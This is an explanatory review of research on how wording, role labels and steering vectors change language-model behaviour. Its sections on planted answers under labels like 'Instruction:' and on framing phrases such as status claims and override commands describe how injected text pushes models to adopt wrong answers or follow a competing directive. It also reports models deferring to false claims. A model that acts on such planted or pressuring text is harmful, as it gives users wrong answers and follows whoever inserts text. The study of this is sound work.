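Another rewrite shows a weakness in the measures. Asked to make a news article much more informal, the trained model began: "So like Natalia Kills is just totally getting roasted on Twitter right now". The formality score dropped from 56.7 to 39.4. But the filler lengthened the average sentence from 23 words to 33, which raised the measured reading difficulty from grade 9.9 to 12.6. This counted as a side effect, though many readers would probably find the new version annoying rather than difficult.

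Chang and colleagues checked their formulas by having a language model judge which of two versions was more formal, harder to read and so on. The model's judgements matched the formulas 84% of the time on length, 73% on both formality and reading difficulty, and 67% on variety of vocabulary. The model was small, so a mismatch doesn't show that the formula was wrong. Still, the formality score is a rough measure of what people mean by formality.

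### Style traits in summaries and emails

Chang and colleagues varied the source text but always asked for a rewrite. In *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation*, Subbiah, Hall and McKeown (2026) tested whether a style carries over from one writing task to another, using 36 style traits and two small open models, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama3.1-8B-Instruct. They induced each style with steering vectors, which change a model's internal activations, instead of requesting it in the prompt.

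They learned each vector by comparing answers that had the trait with answers that lacked it, all given to general questions such as what makes a good cup of coffee. They also used general questions to tune how strongly to apply the vectors. Then they applied them while the models wrote summaries and emails based on news articles, forum posts, paper reviews and other documents.

On the general questions, formal tone, informal tone, bullet points and a step-by-step structure were among the ten most effective traits in both models. Tweet style, rhyme and screenplay style were among the ten least effective. Subbiah and colleagues suggest that a vector works best for traits that affect the whole text and resemble how models already write. Rhyme, for instance, mostly affects the ends of lines.

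The ranking changed with the task. In both models, the vector for headers and sub-headers worked poorly in summaries, and the vector for second-person narrative worked poorly in emails. Tweet style became much stronger in summaries. More traits weakened in summaries than in emails, which Subbiah and colleagues connect to most summaries being impersonal.

The tasks themselves may explain these changes. A short summary has little text to put under headers, but it is already close to the length of a tweet. In an answer about public speaking, "second person" means giving the reader advice, while in an email based on someone's personal problem, it is less clear who "you" should be. These explanations are guesses, since the experiment doesn't show which features of each trait survived.

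Subbiah and colleagues tested headers and tweet style only in summaries, and second-person narrative only in emails, so the study compares each trait between general questions and one writing task, never between summaries and emails. GPT-4.1-mini scored the answers to general questions from 0 to 100, while GPT-4o scored the summaries and emails from −2 to 2, so some of the apparent loss or gain may come from the change of judge. A push tuned on general questions may also have been too weak or too strong for the new task.

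The uneven transfer suggests that part of what a vector captures is specific to the task it came from. If "tweet style" were the same in every text, a vector for it should work about equally well across tasks. The meaning of a trait word may also depend partly on the task, because making an answer about coffee sound like a tweet takes different changes from making a summary sound like one.

A written request could handle a change of task better than a steering vector does. The model reads "in the style of a tweet" together with the task and can adapt its interpretation, while the vector pushes the model in the same direction every time. A vector's failure on summaries is therefore not evidence that the written request would fail there. Subbiah and colleagues did not compare the two on summaries and emails.

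Combining traits was difficult with vectors too. When Subbiah and colleagues applied two vectors at once to general questions, the average trait score was 16 to 40 points lower out of 100 than with one vector, depending on the model and method. With most methods, the summaries and emails showed no sign of the traits by the time four vectors were combined.

Steering vectors can also change unintended traits. Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, measured how steering towards each of 67 behaviours affected the others in three open models. Side effects were common, and often steering towards one behaviour shifted another but not the reverse. They could largely predict these effects before steering the model. Since a steering vector contains no words to misread, the presence of side effects here makes it less likely that those in rewriting come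 only from vague wording.

### "Formal" for what?

Some of this variation may be appropriate, because "formal" is a relative word, like "tall". A formal email to a colleague would look casual as a court filing, so a model that used one standard of formality for both would misapply the word.

Linguists include a standard of comparison in the meaning of adjectives like "tall". *A CCG-based Compositional Semantics and Inference System for Comparatives* (2019) writes this standard as θ_F(A), the threshold for a property F within a *comparison class* A. "Mary is tall" then means that Mary's height is above θ_tall(A), which is much lower if A is the class of three-year-olds than if it is the class of basketball players. Modifiers also change the threshold. *Connecting degree and polarity* (2021) notes that someone can be "somewhat tall" at a much lower height than "extremely tall" requires.

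*Is the Red Square Big?* (2019) reports that four-year-olds can work out which group of objects a speaker has in mind and judge "tall" or "short" within it. Speakers often leave the group unstated. *A practical introduction to the Rational Speech Act modeling framework* (2021) describes models in which a listener infers it from what they know about the person and the situation. A language model faces the same problem when a user writes "make this formal" above a text without saying where it will go.

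Lipkin, Wong and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating statistical language models as pragmatic reasoners*, found that an older OpenAI model could already do something similar with the word "strong". Their prompt described a tug-of-war game in which players' average strength was 30 for beginners, 50 for intermediates and 70 for professionals. They then compared the model's estimates of Jack's strength with those of 30 people, given descriptions such as "very strong for a beginner". The estimates were significantly similar for 17 of 18 sentences, including some that implied the group without naming it, with phrases such as "someone new to the game".

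The model did worse with opposites and negation. In a version without the leagues, it set the threshold for "weak" too high. In the main set, it matched people on only half of the sentences with a negation. Lipkin and colleagues also gave the model the averages for each group, which a user asking for a formal email doesn't do. The study therefore shows that a model can shift the standard of a relative word, but not that it has learned the right standard for each kind of document.

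This excuses the rewrites in Chang and colleagues' test less than it might seem, because every request there was comparative. Mary can be taller than John even if neither of them is tall, and a text message can become more formal without meeting any standard of formality. The source text is the point of comparison, so a model that is asked to make it more formal and makes it less formal has failed, whatever the genre.

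The objection is stronger when applied to the size of the change. Chang and colleagues put news, Reddit posts, novels and plot summaries on one scale, so "much more formal" always meant at least 14 points on the formality score. An editor might call a much smaller change to a news article "much more formal", because news articles differ less from one another than they do from Reddit posts. Chang and colleagues themselves expected some miscalibration, because models may not share their cut-offs for "slightly" and "much".

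Tabach (2026), in *Does Slightly Mean Somewhat?*, shows how much the effect of such words can depend on the starting point. He told Claude Haiku 4.5 what share of a team's time went to innovation and asked it to raise that share, using ten different words such as "slightly", "considerably" and "drastically". From a starting share of 0% or 5%, the stronger words led to shares about 40 percentage points higher than the weaker ones. From 75%, all ten words typically led to 80%. From 89%, the model raised the share a little for "slightly" but left it unchanged for "considerably", apparently because there was no room for a considerable increase.

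Some of this is sensible, since 75% can't rise by 40 points. But a user would probably not expect "considerably" to do less than "slightly". Tabach tested one model on one task and has no human answers for comparison, so it isn't clear which of these readings people would share. If models treat formality the same way, "much more formal" may mean a large part of the remaining distance, and a reasonable rewrite would then fall short of a fixed cut-off of 0.5.

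Side effects are harder to excuse in this way. The default prompt in Chang and colleagues' test told the models to change nothing beyond what was asked, even if the result sounded unnatural, so a model that also made the text longer or harder to read was ignoring an explicit instruction. That instruction is stricter than most users would want. Someone who asks a model to turn a text message into a formal letter, for example, expects the extra words of a greeting and a sign-off. The test may therefore overstate how often such changes would bother users.

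A fairer test of the relative reading would give models and human editors the same text and the plain request "make this formal", and vary only whether the text was going to a colleague, a landlord or a court. If the editors' versions differed by recipient, a good model's versions should differ in the same way. Lipkin and colleagues made this kind of comparison for "strong", but none of these studies made it for "formal".

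## The words "Instruction:", "Reference:" and "Example:" in front of the same sentence

Programs that use a language model often paste extra text into its prompt, such as a search result or a note from an earlier conversation. They usually put a short heading like "Reference:" or "Example:" in front of it, and whoever writes the template may think of this as mere tidiness. Such a heading is a *role label*, because it tells the model what the text is for. (Label names such as PROTEST are different, since they are the answers a model chooses between.)

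Zhu, Li and Liu (2026), in *Discourse-Role Labels as Presentation-Time Variables for Context Use in Large Language Models*, changed only the role label in front of the same pasted text. They used 500 questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU with ten answer options per question. For each question, a script picked one wrong option at random, and the prompt opened with a sentence giving it as the answer. For one question, this line was "Reference: The answer is (A). Store of value" in one version and "Example: The answer is (A). Store of value" in another. The question and its options came next, followed by an instruction to reply with the option letter only.

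The *adoption rate* is the share of questions on which the model gives the planted answer:

adoption rate under a label = questions answered with the planted option / all questions asked under that label

A model that gives the planted answer to 400 of the 500 questions has an adoption rate of 80%. Each question keeps the same planted answer under every label, so differences in adoption rate between labels can't come from one label having more tempting wrong answers.

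Without the planted sentence, GPT-5.5 answered 85.4% of the questions correctly. With it, the adoption rates were as follows.

| Label | Adoption rate |
| --- | --- |
| Instruction: | 95.6% |
| Reference: | 80.2% |
| No label | 72.4% |
| Evidence: | 71.6% |
| Example: | 11.4% |

On 421 questions, GPT-5.5 gave the planted answer under "Instruction:" but not under "Example:", and it never did the reverse. The sentence changed most answers even without a label. Adding "Instruction:" raised the rate of planted answers by 23 points. "Example:" had the largest effect of any label here, lowering the rate by 61 points by making the model disregard the sentence.

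### Other models and an invented label

Zhu and colleagues repeated the test on three more models.

| Model | Correct without the sentence | Adoption, no label | Adoption, "Instruction:" | Adoption, "Example:" |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.5 | 85.4% | 72.4% | 95.6% | 11.4% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 77.4% | 44.6% | 74.8% | 5.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 42.0% | 61.0% | 81.2% | 7.8% |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 29.4% | 73.4% | 85.4% | 32.0% |

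"Example:" had the lowest adoption rate of any label in every model, but the order of the other labels varied. On Qwen2.5, "Hint:" had a higher rate (89.0%) than "Instruction:". On Llama, the invented word "Zorple:" had the highest rate, 88.4%. "Zorple" has no meaning that could mark a sentence as authoritative, yet adoption was 15 points higher with it than with no label. Part of the effect on Llama must therefore come from having any word and a colon in front of the sentence. Perhaps the format alone marks the sentence as something the prompt's author put there on purpose.

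The adoption rate also counts some answers that the sentence did not cause. Without the sentence, Llama gets 70.6% of the questions wrong, and if those errors were spread evenly over the nine wrong options, it would choose the planted one about 8% of the time. For GPT-5.5, the same calculation gives less than 2%. Ravikiran and Vohra (2026), in *When Models Defer to Wrong Answers*, correct for this by counting only questions that a model first answered correctly. In their tests, which also planted wrong answers, this cut GPT-5.4's rate from 21.4% to 10.1%. A similar correction would matter for Llama and Qwen2.5, but it is far too small to explain a gap of 53 points or more between two labels.

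The wording of the planted sentence matters too. When Zhu and colleagues tried six sentence templates on Qwen2.5, the highest adoption rate for any label was 23.5%, against 10.2% for "Example:". The labels stayed in the same order, but most of the gap between them disappeared. Translating the sentence into Chinese while keeping the English labels made much less difference. GPT-5.5 still adopted 93.8% of the planted answers under "Instruction:" and 13.0% under "Example:".

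### Labels inside labels

If "Reference:" worked like a trigger word, it would raise adoption wherever it appeared. Zhu and colleagues checked this on GPT-5.5 by putting one label inside another.

| Labels | Adoption rate |
| --- | --- |
| Reference: | 82.6% |
| Example: [Reference: …] | 28.2% |
| Reference: [Example: …] | 26.2% |
| Example: | 11.0% |
| Example: [Instruction: …] | 5.8% |

They conclude that a label has a scope, so a reference quoted within an example counts as part of the example. This makes sense, but the two orders of "Reference:" and "Example:" gave nearly the same adoption rate. A cruder rule, that "Example:" lowers adoption wherever it appears, fits these numbers about as well.

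On Qwen2.5 they also measured how far the model leaned towards each answer before it wrote anything:

gap = log p(planted answer) − log p(correct answer)

A gap of zero means the two answers are equally likely. The average gap was 9.2 under "Instruction:", 9.1 under "Reference:" and −5.7 under "Example:". If these are natural logarithms, the planted answer was typically about 10,000 times as likely as the correct one under "Instruction:", while the correct answer was about 300 times as likely as the planted one under "Example:". Changing one word therefore shifted the odds by a factor of about three million. Because the reply is a single letter, these probabilities measure the same choice in more detail and are not independent evidence, but they show that the labels did more than change close decisions.

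### When the model has to work the answer out

The models almost stopped adopting wrong answers when Zhu and colleagues switched to GSM8K, the school maths problems that Kojima and colleagues used. GPT-5.5 never adopted the wrong answer in a "previous solution", and another DeepSeek model adopted 7.5% of wrong answers given as a hint in Chinese. Zhu and colleagues argue that a planted statement influences a model most when it can reuse the statement directly as its answer, and little when it has to derive a number.

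That comparison changed several things at once, because the maths problems also had a different kind of cue and no lettered options. MMLU-Pro contains many maths and physics questions too, and GPT-5.5 probably gave the planted answer to most of them, since its overall adoption rate under "Instruction:" was 95.6%. The need for arithmetic alone therefore doesn't seem to stop a model from adopting a planted answer.

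Kawada and Kellis (2026), in *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models*, gave nine open-weight models wrong values, such as a calculator's report that 4 × 28 + 15 is 137, when the answer is 127. Acceptance depended heavily on which wrong value the models were given. They accepted their own most common error on 65% to 99% of trials. Gemma-4-31B accepted 65% of these errors but only 6% of comparable errors that it would not have made itself. The stated source also mattered, as "My calculator showed" a value was more persuasive than "I believe the answer is" the same value in all nine models, with a median difference of about 18 points.

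By contrast, *The Self-Correction Illusion* (Chen, Su and colleagues, 2026) reports that models almost always resisted wrong claims from outside on tasks where they wrote out their reasoning, including GSM8K-style problems. They adopted the wrong claim in at most one of the 30 problems in each test (3.3%). Adding a single instruction to trust the claim without verifying it removed this resistance.

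The difference may therefore depend more on whether the reply includes working than on whether the subject is arithmetic. A model that works through the steps gets its own number, which it can compare with the planted one. The main MMLU-Pro test asked for only a letter, so the replies could not include visible working. Running the same 500 questions with reasoning before the answer would test this directly.

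However, a model that can identify a wrong answer may still adopt it. Kawada and Kellis first asked models whether proposed solutions to logic puzzles were valid. When they later offered each model the solutions it had correctly rejected, the models adopted 93% to 100% of them.

### An order, an answer key or a false claim

"Instruction: The answer is (B)" can naturally be read as an order to answer B. Someone who saw that line at the top of a quiz might write B while knowing it was wrong. On that reading, the 95.6% for GPT-5.5 measures obedience, and it would be unfair to call it an error.

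Two variants of the test help to check this. In the first, Zhu and colleagues removed the option letters and asked for a short phrase, so the model had no letter to output on command. In the second, they kept the letters but phrased the answer as a report: "A background passage states that the answer is (A)."

| GPT-5.5, adoption rate | No label | Reference: | Instruction: | Example: |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
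| Original test | 72.4% | 80.2% | 95.6% | 11.4% |
| Short phrase as answer | 15.2% | 76.0% | 52.6% | 5.2% |
| Report of a passage | 29.8% | 39.4% | 39.2% | 23.2% |

Without the letters, "Instruction:" lost 43 points and "Reference:" lost only four. This is roughly what we would expect if much of the adoption under "Instruction:" came from models obeying an order to output a letter. The variant that reports a passage is hard to read as an order, and in it "Instruction:" had no advantage over "Reference:". Neither variant is a perfect test, since a model can also obey an order to write "store of value". Still, obedience probably accounts for a good part of the 95.6%.

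It does not explain "Reference:", because a reference gives no orders. But taking an answer from a reference can be sensible. Suppose that a model is 85% sure of its own answer, with the other 15% spread evenly over the nine remaining options. Suppose also that the source is right with probability r and, when wrong, is equally likely to name any wrong option. By the Bayes formula used earlier, the weights of the two answers are:

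answer named by the source: (0.15 / 9) × r

model's own answer: 0.85 × (1 − r) / 9

The first is larger when 0.15r > 0.85(1 − r), which simplifies to r > 0.85. So the model should switch whenever the source is right more often than the model is. A textbook answer key would easily meet this condition, and the model has no way to detect that the researchers chose this answer because it was false. A worked example isn't presented as the answer to this particular question, so ignoring it is sensible too.

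Only some models behave roughly like this. Ravikiran and Vohra gave models a wrong answer, said that a source "correct N% of the time" had chosen it, and counted how often a model switched from a correct answer to that one.

| Model | Source right 20% of the time | 50% | 90% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma-4-31B | 1.3% | 8.8% | 58.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2.6% | 2.1% | 20.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 7.4% | 7.0% | 9.6% |
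| Qwen3-32B | 27.3% | 28.2% | 25.9% |

Gemma and Claude gave much more weight to the reliable source. Qwen3-32B followed a usually wrong source just as often as a usually right one, so it doesn't seem to have weighed the evidence. It may simply have repeated the option it had just read.

These prompts described somebody's choice, as in "A subject expert chose option X", and contained no instruction. The rates were mostly well below those in the role-label test, at 41.1% for the expert across four models and 12.5% for "most people". The two studies tested different sets of models, so the wording may not explain the whole difference.

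Models accept plain claims at high rates in some settings. In *Authority Bias in Language Models*, Kumar and Chopra (2026) asked trivia questions with free-form answers instead of option letters. They added a note worded as information, "According to the verified source, the answer is", followed by a wrong answer. In seven of eight models, the note overturned 45% to 88% of the answers that had been correct without it. Gemini 3.1 Pro showed no increase in wrong answers.

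Going along with such claims looks more like revising an answer on new information than like trying to please or obey someone. In *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026) told four models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Opus 5, that only factual correctness counted, and that either the user or only a private grader would see the answer. A false belief stated by the user shifted the answers by a similar amount in both cases. The models also followed experts, textbooks and tools more readily than they followed the user.

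A model that resists planted answers may also reject correct ones. When half of the suggestions were correct, Shapira and colleagues found that Claude Opus 5 adopted 21% of the user's suggestions and Claude Sonnet 5 adopted 78%. When the same suggestions came from a credible source, the figures were 27% and 98%. Opus 5 was harder to mislead, but it would also have been harder to correct, even for a user who was reliably right.

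### Two directives in competition

It is easier to study whether a model obeys a text when the text is a directive. In *Measuring Pragmatic Influence in LLM Instructions*, Geng, Abend and colleagues (2026) put two incompatible directives in one message, such as one to argue that remote work improves productivity and another to argue that it reduces it. Each directive also included an instruction not to mention opposing views. They then added a short phrase before the second directive and checked which directive the model followed.

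The researchers call these phrases *pragmatic framing*, meaning words that suggest how to take a request without changing the task. They wrote 400 of them, covering 13 strategies, which include claiming status ("As your system administrator…"), appealing to past favours ("I've been patient and understanding with you"), and using urgency, guilt or a fictional role. They tested the phrases on five open-weight models with 50 pairs of directives, presenting each pair in both orders. Another language model sorted the replies, and its results matched the researchers' own on all 200 replies they checked by hand.

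With no phrase, the models tried to do both tasks in 75% to 97% of cases. For a fair comparison, Geng and colleagues also inserted *lorem ipsum*, the nonsense Latin that designers use as filler, in the same position and at similar lengths. The table shows how often each model followed only the second directive.

| Model | Nothing added | Nonsense text | Framing phrase | Rise over nonsense text |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
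| Kimi-K2 | 2.0% | 12.0% | 40.0% | 28.0 points (233%) |
| Mistral-Small-24B | 3.0% | 21.3% | 44.3% | 23.0 points (108%) |
| Qwen3-235B | 2.0% | 42.1% | 63.7% | 21.6 points (51%) |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 2.0% | 42.1% | 60.1% | 18.0 points (43%) |
| Mistral-7B | 10.0% | 14.2% | 26.6% | 12.4 points (88%) |

The increases of 43% to 233% are relative to each model's rate with nonsense text. The range looks wide partly because Kimi-K2 started so low. In percentage points, the increases are between 12 and 28.

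The nonsense text was an important control. On the Qwen models, it alone accounted for about two thirds of the total effect, and the models sometimes used it as a heading in their replies. Comparing the framing phrases only with no phrase would have attributed that two thirds to the phrases' meaning. With the control, neither the position of the second directive nor the presence of a few extra words before it can explain the remaining rise.

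The control does not rule out that any ordinary English phrase would have had the same effect. Many of the framing phrases end with words such as "Please help me now with", which point to the second directive regardless of the social pressure before them. A bland phrase such as "Here is the next task" would test this. Readable English before a directive does not always favour it, since phrases from the weakest strategy, which presented the task as hypothetical (such as "In a theoretical framework, how would you approach"), did worse than nonsense text on three of the five models.

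The strategies ranked similarly on all five models. Appeals to past favours, claims of status and direct override commands were the strongest overall, and hypotheticals and appeals to what others do were the weakest. A model that follows an override command such as "Make this the sole focus right now" is obeying a clear request about which directive to put first. An appeal to past favours, such as a reminder of the user's patience, gives no reason to argue one side of the remote-work question over the other, yet these appeals led Qwen3-Next-80B to follow only the second directive 80.1% of the time, compared with 71.6% for the override commands.

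## How a model represents a task told by instruction or by example

The instruction "Give the past tense of go" and the examples "jump: jumped, see: saw, go:" should both lead a model to answer "went". Comparing the outputs can show that both prompts work, but researchers have to look at the model's internal activations to find out whether it represents the task the same way each time. If every way of asking produced the same representation, researchers could look for that representation to check whether a model had understood an instruction.

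### Building a function vector

A language model processes text in layers. For each token it keeps a *hidden state*, a long list of numbers that every layer updates by addition. Some of these additions come from *attention heads*, components that bring in information from earlier tokens. Todd, Li and colleagues (2023) found in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models* that a few heads carry much of the information about which task a set of examples demonstrates. The sum of these heads' average outputs is a *function vector*. Adding it to a hidden state while the model processes a prompt without examples can make the model do the task.

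For the past tense, the method works like this:

1. Write many prompts that each contain several example pairs and a new verb, such as "jump: jumped, see: saw, go:", and keep those that the model answers correctly.
2. Record what each attention head adds to the hidden state at the last token (here the colon), and average this over the prompts. Averaging removes most of what is specific to "go" and keeps what the prompts have in common.
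3. Shuffle the answers, so that a prompt reads "jump: saw, see: jumped, go:". The examples no longer show a consistent task, and "went" becomes less likely.
4. Run the shuffled prompts again, replacing one head's output with its average from step 2, and measure how much more likely "went" becomes. Do this for every head.
5. Average these increases over many tasks and select the heads with the largest. In GPT-J, an early open model, Todd and colleagues selected 10 of 448.
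6. Add up the selected heads' averages for the past tense. This sum is the function vector.
7. Give the model only "go:", add the vector to the hidden state at the last token about a third of the way through the layers, and let the model continue.

The score in step 4 is a difference between two probabilities:

effect of a head = p(went | shuffled prompt, head's output replaced) − p(went | shuffled prompt)

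For example, if replacing a head's output raises the probability of "went" from 10% to 14%, that head's score is 0.04. The method uses the same ten heads for every task, but their average outputs differ from task to task, so each task has its own vector.

Todd and colleagues tested the vector on questions that each model could answer when it saw ten examples. Without examples, GPT-J answered 5.5% of these questions correctly across six tasks, and adding the vector raised this to 57.5%. The larger Llama 2 70B went from 8.2% to 83.8%. With the vector, GPT-J did worst on the past tense, at 19.7%, compared with 83.2% for naming capital cities.

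The vectors also worked in ordinary sentences. GPT-J completed "The word 'daily' means" with "every day", but with the English-to-French vector it wrote "tous les jours".

Todd and colleagues' past-tense vector must do more than make past-tense words more likely. When they converted it directly into words, the top results included "received", "changed" and "killed", but a new vector that they built to favour the same top 100 words scored only 4.4%.

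*Just-in-time and distributed task representations in language models* (2025) reports that function vectors tend to work only at the colon before the answer, and that they had not yet gotten Gemma 3 models to perform the tasks without examples.

### Instructions and examples use mostly different heads

In *Do different prompting methods yield a common task representation in language models?*, Davidson, Gureckis and colleagues (2025) built function vectors from instructions such as "Map a country to its capital city". Instead of shuffled examples, they used text with no information about the task, including Wikipedia passages and instructions for other tasks. Across about 50 simple tasks, the instruction vectors raised accuracy on prompts with no instruction from below 20% to above 50% in the best models.

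The 20 most influential heads for instructions and the 20 most influential for examples had seven heads in common in Llama-3.2-3B and four in Llama-3.1-8B. The 8B model has 1,024 heads, so two random sets of 20 would have 0.4 in common on average. Its overlap is about ten times that, but most of the heads still differ in both models.

Adding both vectors usually helped more than adding one, which is consistent with the two containing different information. However, adding the same vector twice worked about as well in some models, so part of the gain came from stronger steering.

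Davidson and colleagues also mixed the two methods. They took the heads selected with instructions but used those heads' average outputs on example prompts, and then did the reverse. Both mixtures performed worse than the matched vectors, but instruction heads with example outputs usually lost less accuracy than the reverse. They conclude that following an instruction relies on heads that play a minor part in learning from examples, while the heads that matter most for examples are less useful for instructions. I'm not sure the test establishes this, because examples may leave a stronger signal in many heads, which would also favour the mixture that used example outputs.

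*Post-training*, which turns a model that only continues text into an assistant, mainly affected the instruction vectors. The OLMo 2 developers released their model at several stages, so Davidson and colleagues could test each one. Example vectors worked at every stage. Instruction vectors improved after the model learned to imitate good responses, and again after it learned from preferences between responses. The final stage, reinforcement learning, made little difference.

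They also added instruction vectors from post-trained models to the corresponding base models. This raised the accuracy of three base models nearly to that of their post-trained versions, but did little for the small Llama-3.2 models. Those three base models could apparently do the tasks already, and post-training had mostly improved how they inferred the task from the instruction. Venhoff and colleagues similarly found that training for reasoning mostly taught models when to use steps they could already take.

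### Heads that describe the task in words

A year later, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs*, reported much more overlap between instructions and examples. They converted each head's output into words and selected the heads whose words described the task, which they call *lexical task heads*. For the prompt "The antonym of push is", for example, one head's output gave words such as "opposite" and "reverse".

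Across 17 tasks in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an average of 73% of these heads were the same for instructions and examples. The heads also had similar effects under both kinds of prompt. Yang and colleagues took the heads' average outputs from prompts about capitals and copied them into a prompt containing only "Japan:". The model then named the capital more often, whether the outputs came from instructions or from examples. Outputs from prompts about currencies did not have this effect.

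The results don't conflict, because the two papers selected heads in different ways. Davidson and colleagues chose the heads with the largest effect on the answer, while Yang and colleagues chose those with a readable description of the task. Yang and colleagues also used a lenient threshold, since a head qualified if one of its top ten words matched a list in at least 10% of prompts. *Causality ≠ Invariance* (2026) found a similar split within one set of models. The 20 heads that most affected the answer had almost no overlap with the 20 whose representation of a concept changed least across prompt formats.

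The papers don't conflict, because neither claims to have found the whole representation of a task. Davidson and colleagues say they can't rule out a common representation that their method missed. Yang and colleagues found that the heads they identified accounted for between 10% and 90% of performance, depending on the task, so other mechanisms must matter too.

A model that uses the same heads in two tasks doesn't necessarily treat the tasks alike. One head's output gave "cities" for a question about capitals and "companies" for a question about manufacturers. *Function-Vector Heads Are Two Populations* (2026) found heads that pushed the model toward the correct answer in one task and away from it in another.

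Lexical task heads also help explain why one wording works better than another. They were more active for prompts that the model answered correctly, and increasing their activity corrected the answers to some of the prompts that had failed. Yang and colleagues also tested ambiguous examples, such as "Siri: Apple; Hwasong-6: North Korea; Bluesmobile:". The intended answer was Dodge, the maker of the car, but North Korea is both the maker of the Hwasong-6 missile and its country, and the model answered "America". Such prompts activated the heads for "country" more and those for "producer" less than unambiguous examples did. This is consistent with the competing readings that Bigelow and colleagues describe.

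### The same task in eight templates

A vector is more useful if it still works when the wording changes. Nadaf (2026), in *Steerable but Not Decodable*, tested whether vectors do, using 12 tasks, six models of 7 to 9 billion parameters and eight templates per task. The templates for antonyms included "The opposite of hot is", "antonym(hot) =" and "What is the antonym of hot?".

Nadaf took the average hidden state over 15 prompts with correct examples and subtracted the average over 15 prompts without examples, rather than selecting attention heads. This *difference in means* is also a common way to extract steering vectors for style and other traits. He then tested each vector on its own template and on the seven others. The table shows the results for some of the tasks on the base version of Llama-3.1-8B.

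| Task | Own template | Other templates |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Past tense | 89.2% | 79.3% |
| Plural | 84.5% | 88.7% |
| English to Spanish | 83.3% | 65.6% |
| Antonym | 73.8% | 74.4% |
| Capital city | 66.5% | 63.2% |
| Capital first letter | 41.3% | 34.8% |
| Synonym | 35.7% | 31.6% |

Across the nine tasks Nadaf reports for this model, the average fell only from about 61% to 56%. Changing the style of the template, say from a question to a formula, made no measurable difference. He left out three tasks, including reversing the letters of a word, because their vectors scored below 10% even on their own templates.

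These vectors seem to transfer much better than the style vectors that Subbiah and colleagues took from general questions and applied to summaries and emails. But Nadaf's test was easier, because it changed only the wording around the same task.

The scores may also be inflated, for two reasons. He tried many layers and strengths and reported the best result. And every template contained a word that named the task, such as "antonym" or "past tense", so the vector had to strengthen a request already in the prompt, whereas Todd and colleagues' vectors had to supply the task to a prompt like "go:". This difference may be part of why the past tense scored so much higher here than their 19.7%, though the models and methods also differ.

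Vectors that pointed in similar directions often did not work equally well across templates. Once Nadaf accounted for the task, similarity explained at most about one additional percentage point of the variation in transfer. Comparing vectors' directions is therefore a poor substitute for testing what they do.

### A repair that only changed the label

A vector can also raise a test score without improving how the model does the task. Yuan and Vlachos (2026), in *Evaluating the Semantic Specificity of Representation Steering in Language Models*, studied a model that had to decide whether one statement followed from another or contradicted it. For example, the right label is "entailment" when "Alice is a friend of Bob" is paired with "Bob is a friend of Alice", and "contradiction" when "Alice is married to Bob" is paired with "Alice is married to Alice".

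The small model Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct answered "entailment" almost every time and recognised none of 4,957 contradictions. Yuan and Vlachos built a steering vector from the difference between its activations when it was right and when it was wrong. They added this vector near the end of the network, on the contradiction items only, and accuracy on those items rose to 100%. Taken alone, this result suggests that the vector repaired the model's reasoning.

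Yuan and Vlachos then added the same vector on entailment items, which the model already handled well. They call this test *Cross-Rule Transfer*. If the model had learned to recognise contradictions, it should have kept getting these items right. But accuracy dropped from 99.6% to 40.4%, and the model wrongly answered "contradiction" on 298 of 500 items.

The way they built the vector explains this. The model had been right on entailment items and wrong on contradictions, so the difference between right and wrong answers was also the difference between the two labels. The vector could therefore encode which label to favour without encoding anything about logic.

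Two other checks support this explanation. The first left out the vector and instead shifted the scores from which the model picks its next word in favour of one label. This gave the same accuracy as the vector on the original task and on three other reasoning tests. The match is less surprising because Yuan and Vlachos had set the size of the shift to imitate the vector.

The second check is more convincing. The model wrote out its reasoning before giving a label, so Yuan and Vlachos could add the vector at different points. Adding it only during the reasoning fixed none of the contradiction items, while adding it only at the label fixed all of them, so the vector took effect after the model had finished reasoning.

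Researchers could make the same mistake with a written directive. Suppose a user adds "look carefully for contradictions", and the model goes from always answering "entailment" to always answering "contradiction". Its score would rise from 0% to 100% on a test made up only of contradictions, but stay at 50% on a test with equal numbers of contradictions and entailments. So before claiming that a model understood the directive, a researcher should also test it on items where the other label is correct, and count how often it gives each label. Yuan and Vlachos tested only vectors, but this check needs no access to a model's internals.

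The main result comes from one very small model. The second model, Qwen-3.5-9B-Instruct, was right on only 45.2% of the entailment items to begin with, so it could not properly test the result. But the paper reports a similar collapse, to 35.4%, on more natural sentences from the MNLI dataset.

This objection applies less to the past-tense vector, because a push towards any single word could not turn both "go" into "went" and "see" into "saw". Tests with a different answer for each item therefore give better evidence than two-label tests that a vector or a directive conveyed a task.

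### Setting the strength by context

The vector in the contradiction test did harm partly because it pushed equally hard on every item, including those that needed no push. In *Contextual Linear Activation Steering of Language Models*, Hsu, Beaglehole and colleagues (2026) propose a method, CLAS, that adjusts the push to the text. Ordinary steering adds a direction d to the hidden state h with a fixed strength α:

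new h = h + α × d

CLAS calculates the strength from the hidden state itself:

new h = h + (c · h + b) × d

Here c is a learned list of weights, c · h multiplies each number in h by its weight and adds up the results, and b is a learned constant. The result can be large for one token and close to zero for the next, or negative, which reverses the push. Each layer has its own d, c and b. Hsu and colleagues usually found the directions from 200 labelled prompts, then learned c and b from ten prompts with good answers.

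They tested CLAS on 11 tasks and four models, without stating the task in the prompt. Using the same directions, CLAS raised average accuracy from 65.1% with a fixed strength to 86.5% on Qwen2.5-7B, and from 51.3% to 58.9% on Llama-3.2-1B, the smallest model. The table shows averages over the four models.

| Task | Fixed strength | CLAS |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Avoiding repetition | 58.5% | 93.8% |
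| Step-by-step maths (GSM8K) | 42.0% | 76.0% |
| Translation into Chinese or French | 43.3% | 65.0% |
| C++ solutions | 57.0% | 62.5% |
| Positive sentiment | 86.0% | 87.5% |
| Overly complex vocabulary | 81.8% | 77.0% |

A fixed push already worked well for sentiment and vocabulary, probably because they need much the same change throughout the text. CLAS helped much more with maths problems and translation, which require different things at different points. It could also make one part of an answer more positive and another more negative while leaving a copied passage unchanged. Each task had only 50 test prompts per model, so the small differences in the table may be noise.

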